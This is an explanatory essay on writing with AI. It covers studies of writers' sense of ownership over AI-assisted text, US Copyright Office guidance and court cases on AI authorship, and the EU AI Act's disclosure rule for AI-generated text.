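Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, varied the length of the prompts people wrote for a model. Thirty-one participants each produced four stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns. They wrote one story alone. For each of the other three, they wrote a prompt of a required length, and GPT-3.5 turned it into a story that they could not edit or regenerate. The ownership score is the average of four ratings from 1 to 7: personal ownership,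 responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection.

| What the participant wrote | Average words | Average minutes | Ownership (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 3 | 5.3 | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 67 | 3.9 | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 160 | 8.4 | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 171 | 9.5 | 6.29 |

Longer prompts clearly increased writers' sense of ownership. The biggest increase came when writers went from three words to a few dozen, about enough to say what happens in the story. Many of the longer prompts were partly or wholly story, and 25 of 62 contained only plot details and read like unfinished drafts.

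People who wrote the longest prompts typed nearly as many words as those who wrote the story themselves, and took almost as long, but rated their ownership 1.7 points lower. Joshi and Vogel then asked 34 new people for even longer prompts, up to 250 words. Ownership ratings stayed between 4.5 and 4.7, compared with 6.2 for stories people wrote themselves. So a person can write a prompt longer than the finished story and still feel the story is only partly theirs, presumably because the model chose the final wording.

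In the first experiment, feelings of ownership rose with the number of words written (a correlation of 0.72) and with the similarity between the prompt and the story (0.75). Both correlations were much weaker in the second experiment. Some weakening is to be expected when nobody writes a short prompt, because the prompts vary less.

In a third experiment, Joshi and Vogel tried to get people to write longer prompts without forcing them. Of the 156 participants, 63 had to hold down the submit button for up to 20 or 60 seconds if their prompt was short. Their prompts averaged about 75 words, compared with about 35 among people with an ordinary button, though many still wrote very short prompts and held the button. The researchers didn't ask for ownership ratings after each story, so this experiment doesn't show that the nudge made people feel more like authors.

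### Sharing a document, or being led through one

*Beyond chat*, by Ocampo, Bown and Grace, compared a chat-only tool, where the writer can't edit the text directly, with one that added an editor where both the person and the AI could write. In June 2023, 23 visitors to a Sydney museum wrote a short science fiction story with one of the two tools, both based on GPT-3.5. People with the shared editor more often said that the story contained their own words, and less often that the AI did most of the work, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The answers may also describe what people wrote rather than feelings of ownership, because the editor let them type their own sentences. The study doesn't report how much of each story they wrote.

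The participants' comments are more informative than their ownership scores. One chat-only participant supplied all the ideas but still felt "like I was cheating somehow". Another, who used the shared editor, wrote a simple story, asked the AI for more description and bigger words, and found that the style "no longer feels like mine." A single ownership score would combine these two concerns, one about not doing the writing and the other about losing one's own voice.

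A later study by Ocampo and colleagues gave 25 people an improved editor but had no comparison group. Several participants wanted the software to highlight the AI's changes. One participant was no longer sure which parts were their own, so even the writer may not know how much of a text came from the model.

*COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that keeps asking the writer to take part. It leads the writer through seven steps, from setting a goal and brainstorming to a final review, and offers choices or asks for opinions. Fourteen graduate students each wrote two blog posts of 750 to 1,000 words, one with CoWriter and one with an ordinary chat window and shared document. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The students responded directly to 235 of CoWriter's questions and suggestions, and to 109 from the ordinary version.

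Eleven of the 14 participants favored CoWriter on ownership and one favored the ordinary version. But the ownership question was about willingness to publish the post under one's own name, and the postcard experiments show that people will sign texts they don't think of as theirs. CoWriter also linked claims to short passages in the sources, while the ordinary version cited much longer ones, so some participants may have been more willing to publish because they could check the facts more easily. Participants' other answers are better evidence of a real change in ownership, since they also tended to say that the CoWriter posts better reflected their style and the points they wanted to make.

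Outside readers noticed more personal experience and more distinctive ideas in the CoWriter posts. But these are judgments of individual texts, and Amar and colleagues don't report whether posts on the same topic differed more from one another.

### Does the feeling follow the writer's share?

People feel they own a story they wrote alone, and hardly feel they own one that an AI wrote from three words. Between these extremes, the writer's share of the words is a poor guide to how strongly they feel the story is theirs.

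Who writes first seems to affect how much people feel a text is theirs. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which people felt less ownership when the AI wrote and they edited than when they wrote and the AI edited. In another experiment, paragraph-length suggestions reduced ownership more than sentence-length ones. Both results fit the postcards, where making a few hand edits to a finished text did little to make writers feel it was their own.

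People can feel more in control of a text than its history suggests, as they did in the randomized trials and the reactive writing study. A direct test would compare ownership ratings with adoption scores for the same texts, but none of the ownership experiments did this.

### What the US Copyright Office looks for

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out how the agency applies existing law to AI output. The part on authorship appeared in January 2025. Courts can disagree with the agency's reading of the law.

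Copyright requires a human author and covers expression, meaning the particular words or images, but not the ideas behind them. The work must also be original. In *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that an original work needs only a little creativity and must come from its author instead of being copied. Hard work doesn't make a work original, and the work doesn't have to be new. The Court gave the example of two poets who happen to write the same poem. Each would have a copyright, even though the collective diversity of the two poems would be zero.

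The U.S. Copyright Office concludes that prompts alone, with the technology generally available at the time, don't give the user enough control to be the author of the output. It compares the user to a client who commissions a work and gives the artist detailed suggestions. The client supplies ideas, and the artist turns them into expression. The prompt itself may qualify for copyright if it is creative enough, but that copyright doesn't cover what the model writes in response.

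To illustrate the lack of control, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so Gemini filled them in, and it added a human hand holding the paper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the next time.

This example is less convincing for text, because a written prompt can't contain a picture but can contain sentences that the writer wants in the story. The Office deals with that case separately, as described below.

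In the Copyright Office's view, prompting repeatedly does not make the user the author of the output, however long it takes. The Office likens each new prompt to another roll of the dice and does not count picking the best result as authorship. Some commenters disagreed. One compared the user to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until the picture looks right. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that users should count as authors if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception.

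The dice comparison fits a user who keeps pressing "regenerate", but it fits less well when each prompt adds something, such as the story's setting or ending. In the model by Castro and colleagues, such prompts bring the text closer to what the writer wants. The Office holds that the writer has only added more ideas, while the AI still determines how they are expressed. The disagreement is about how detailed an instruction must be before it counts as more than an idea, and the Office leaves open that better technology could change its conclusion.

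If a person puts their own creative work into the model and it is still perceptible in the output, they remain the author of that part. The Office registered *Rose Enigma*, an image based on the applicant's drawing, because the outlines of the drawing were clearly visible in the result. The registration covers only those human elements. The Office refused to register *Suryast*, a photograph that an AI had redone in the style of Van Gogh, because the photographer's work was no longer clearly visible. The Office also gives a text example, in which a user asks the AI to put a first-person story into the third person.

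**Rewriting and arranging.** A person's changes to AI output can be copyrighted if they are creative enough, but the copyright covers only what the person added. Selecting and arranging AI material can also qualify, though combining only two or three elements is generally not enough. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the U.S. Copyright Office accepted the human-written text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the AI images.

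### What the courts have been asked

The best-known US case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, decides very little for people who edit AI drafts. Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in an image that he said in his application a computer had created autonomously. A federal court rejected the claim in 2023 because Thaler had disclaimed any human role in making the image, and an appeals court agreed in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). That left the lower ruling in place without endorsing it, so the title of Webber's *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned* (2026) overstates the outcome.

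*Allen v. Perlmutter* is closer to how people ordinarily use AI. Jason Allen said he entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times to make an image with Midjourney. The Copyright Office refused to register the image, and he sued in Colorado in September 2024. The case concerns whether a person can become an author by prompting, which Thaler's application did not raise.

Other countries may treat authorship differently. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court found that a man who made an image with Stable Diffusion was its author, citing his more than 150 prompts and later adjustments. Japanese guidelines list the amount of instruction and the number of attempts among the relevant factors. An older UK rule for computer-generated works with no human author treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, but it is unclear how the rule applies to today's AI.

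### Four stories under the Office's approach

In the examples below, four people in the United States each finish a 300-word story. The results follow from the Office's principles, but a real case would depend on its details.

If a writer asks an AI for a story about a difficult decision and submits the draft unchanged, there is no copyright in the text, even if the writer read it carefully and approved it. A stranger could reprint it without infringing the writer's copyright.

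A writer who chooses a draft of a story after twenty prompts has no claim to it if the prompts only gave directions, even if the writer spent an afternoon on them. If one prompt contained a paragraph the writer wrote, and the story still includes it, the writer has a claim to that paragraph.

Suppose a writer replaces 150 words of a 300-word AI draft with new sentences. Copyright covers the new sentences if they are creative enough, which is likely for a passage of fiction, but anyone can still copy the other 150 words. Rewording the draft also doesn't give the writer a right in the model's plot. If the writer only changes scattered commas and synonyms, copyright may not protect any of the text.

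Someone who writes a story and has a model correct the spelling keeps the copyright, since the Copyright Office says that using AI to assist human creativity doesn't affect protection. If the model recasts every sentence, the writer can claim only the parts of their own expression that are still recognizable, and a thorough rewrite might leave little of it. The writer's earlier draft stays protected either way, so it is worth saving.

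The Office considers whether the person's own contribution is creative and sets no minimum percentage, so an adoption score would not decide any of these cases. The rewritten story might score 0.5, but so might one where the writer kept every second sentence of the draft and added only stock phrases.

### When review removes the need for a label

The EU's AI Act addresses the separate question of whether readers must be told about AI use. Article 50(4) requires organizations and professionals to disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This would cover a news article about an election, but normally not a short story or a letter to a landlord. Under the Act's timetable, the duty applies from August 2, 2026.

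The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions must be met. But the article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be or require the reviewer to change anything, so an editor who checks an AI-generated text, finds no mistakes and publishes it unchanged could apparently leave off the label.

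In the United States, the same editor would have no copyright in the article's sentences. The EU exception depends on accountability and US copyright on creative contribution, so meeting one standard is little evidence of meeting the other.

### Owned, protected, distinctive

The table compares the four stories on the three questions. No experiment has tested all of them together, and several entries are inferences from studies described earlier.

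| Story | Feeling of ownership | US copyright | Likely collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft accepted whole | Very low after a three-word prompt, though people may still sign it | None in the model's text | Low, if the prompt was short |
| Draft chosen after twenty prompts | Untested; the effort may raise it | None, apart from the writer's own surviving text | Higher if the prompts say what the writer wants |
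| Draft half rewritten | Untested; probably intermediate | The creative human changes | Higher in wording, less certain in plot |
| Human text polished by AI | Probably high for light corrections, lower if the model rewrites everything | The human expression that survives | High at first, but a full rewrite can reduce it |

The gaps are widest when the ideas and the wording come from different sources. A writer who retells the model's stock plot entirely in their own words can have a copyright in those words and may well feel the story is theirs, even if forty other people tell the same one. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a human plan restored about half of the diversity lost in all-AI stories. A writer who supplies such a plan and accepts the model's prose could end up with an unusual story but no copyright in it if none of the plan's expression survives.
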